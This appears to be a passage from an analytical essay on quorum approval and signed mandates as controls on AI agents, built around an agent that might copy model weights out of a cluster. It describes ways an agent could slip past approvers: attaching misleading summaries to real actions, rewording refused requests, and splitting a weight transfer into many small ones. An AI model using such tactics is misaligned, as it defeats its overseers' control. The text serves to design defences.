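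For joint approval, one person's token can refer to another's, so a verifier can check two approvals of the same session. Dalugoda plans to add m-of-n approval with threshold signatures in a later version. The paper acknowledges that the protocol can't detect when an agent records a real action with a misleading summary. In the running example, a token could preserve the words "send test model to auditor" while the agent sends something else, and the mismatch would go unnoticed unless another program compared the two.

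Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a stronger link to the person. A separate program holds the agent's keys, and the agent can use them only within a mandate that a person has signed with a passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when its authority ends. For actions that need fresh approval, the program sends a summary to the person's device, and their passkey signs a hash of the action's details so that nobody can reuse the approval for a different action.

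This would directly help when an agent acts outside its mandate. If the storage agent's mandate covers only machines inside the cluster, the program refuses the copy without asking anyone. An agent that hands part of its task to another agent can pass on no more authority than it has. But a badly written mandate could still allow the copy, and the person who signed the mandate might not have understood that.

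The program also records refused requests, including those the person denied. For a quorum, these records could reveal an agent that keeps rewording and resubmitting the same transfer.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version and says user studies are needed to show whether people review the prompts carefully. The threat model excludes an approver who knowingly approves something harmful. It also assumes one approver per action, so the company would have to add its own rule for counting officers.

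The four approaches address different gaps:

| Condition | Article 14(5) | Anthropic's two-party control | HDP | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own key share | Partly, through logs | Yes, with a physical key | Only if the person controls the issuer's key | Yes, with a passkey |
| Different people | Yes | Yes | Can link several approvals | One approver |
| Saw the action | Not specified | Not specified | Records a description | Partly, through a summary |
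| Understood it | Training and competence | Justification | No | No |
| Judged independently | Separate verification | Not specified | No | No |
| Free of pressure | Partly, through authority | Not specified | No | No |

The last row is nearly empty, although it lists the crucial condition for stopping leaders who want to take power. A company could adopt all four approaches and still have officers who expect to lose their jobs if they refuse.

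### The dispute over human oversight

Some scholars doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people often can't do what oversight policies expect of them. They miss bad recommendations or override good ones. The policies can then make things worse by giving governments an excuse to use flawed systems. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

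This test is demanding but sensible for the AI company. If the officers approve a third of planted harmful requests, the company shouldn't cite their quorum as a reason to let the storage agent propose weight transfers. It should take that ability away from the agent until the company has a safeguard that works.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, a human operator who had little real control may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators.

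A quorum can easily be misused to blame people for decisions they had little control over. If three officers' names are in a log, the company can say they approved the transfer, even if they had ten minutes, one misleading summary and no realistic way to refuse. Better signatures make the blame harder to escape without giving the officers any more control. The company should therefore also record what the officers saw, how long they had and whether they asked for information they never received.

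Defenders of oversight can reply that a quorum is useful even when its members are poor at finding errors, because it slows the action down, creates witnesses, and gives several people a chance to refuse. An agent that could have copied the weights in an hour has to wait for three people, and leaders who want the copy have to tell at least three people about it.

These benefits are real, but the company could get two of them without a quorum. A mandatory timer would slow the transfer, and an automatic notice to the board would create witnesses. But the chance to refuse requires someone with the power to stop the transfer, so the defenders' case depends mostly on whether officers can and will use that power.

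The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Green's criticism is strongest where the quorum has to catch a subtle mistake or notice that an AI system's analysis is misleading. The defenders' case is strongest where leaders want to do something obviously improper. An officer can recognize that the chief executive shouldn't have a secret copy of the model without understanding a hash, but she needs a safe way to refuse.

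### Irreversibility, urgency and the number of requests

No company can give every request the same scrutiny. A check is worth its price if

h × r × L > c,

where h is the fraction of requests that are harmful, r is how much the check reduces the chance of approving a harmful one, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose three officers each spend two hours researching a request separately, at $150 an hour, and this reduces the chance of approving a harmful request by 10 percentage points. The research costs $900. If a wrongful transfer of the weights would cost the company $1 billion, the research pays for itself even if only nine requests in a million are harmful. For log files whose loss would cost $10,000, it pays for itself only if at least 90% of requests are harmful.

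Much of that difference comes from whether the action can be undone. If the agent moves a log file to the wrong folder, someone can move it back, so the company can spend less on careful approval and more on finding mistakes afterward. Nobody can reliably take back a copy of the weights, so the officers have to understand the transfer and check it separately before it starts. A delay between approval and transfer leaves time to revoke a bad approval, and is one of the cheapest ways to reduce the loss from one.

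Urgency leaves less time for telephone calls, separate research and discussion, which take hours. A device can still check a key and display the signed fields within seconds. The company should decide ahead of time which actions can't wait. If it fears an attack on the cluster, for example, the officers could approve in advance sending an encrypted emergency copy to one named vault, with outside holders keeping the decryption key.

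It also makes sense to require fewer people to stop an action than to start it. One officer could be allowed to halt a transfer or disconnect the storage agent, while resuming would require three signatures. A halt can still do harm if customers depend on the system, and an intruder may try to cause one, but the company can usually recover. A lower threshold for emergency *transfers* would be dangerous, because it would give anyone who wanted the weights a reason to create an emergency.

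As the number of requests grows, one-time costs matter less relative to the costs of each request. Suppose secure devices, registration and a trusted display cost $100,000 in total. That is $10,000 per request for ten requests, but $1 per request for 100,000. The officers' research costs $900 per request, or $90 million for 100,000 requests. A company with many requests should therefore pay for the link and the display, use a narrow policy for routine actions, and save the officers' attention for the rest. The officers then have to understand the policy, since one misunderstanding could affect thousands of actions.

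An agent could also exploit that division by splitting a large transfer into small ones. Under a policy that allows small files, it could copy the weights in a thousand requests without any of them reaching an officer. The policy has to apply to the total data leaving the cluster, however each file is labeled. A limit on outgoing bandwidth, like Anthropic's, helps because the small transfers have to use the same connection as a large one.
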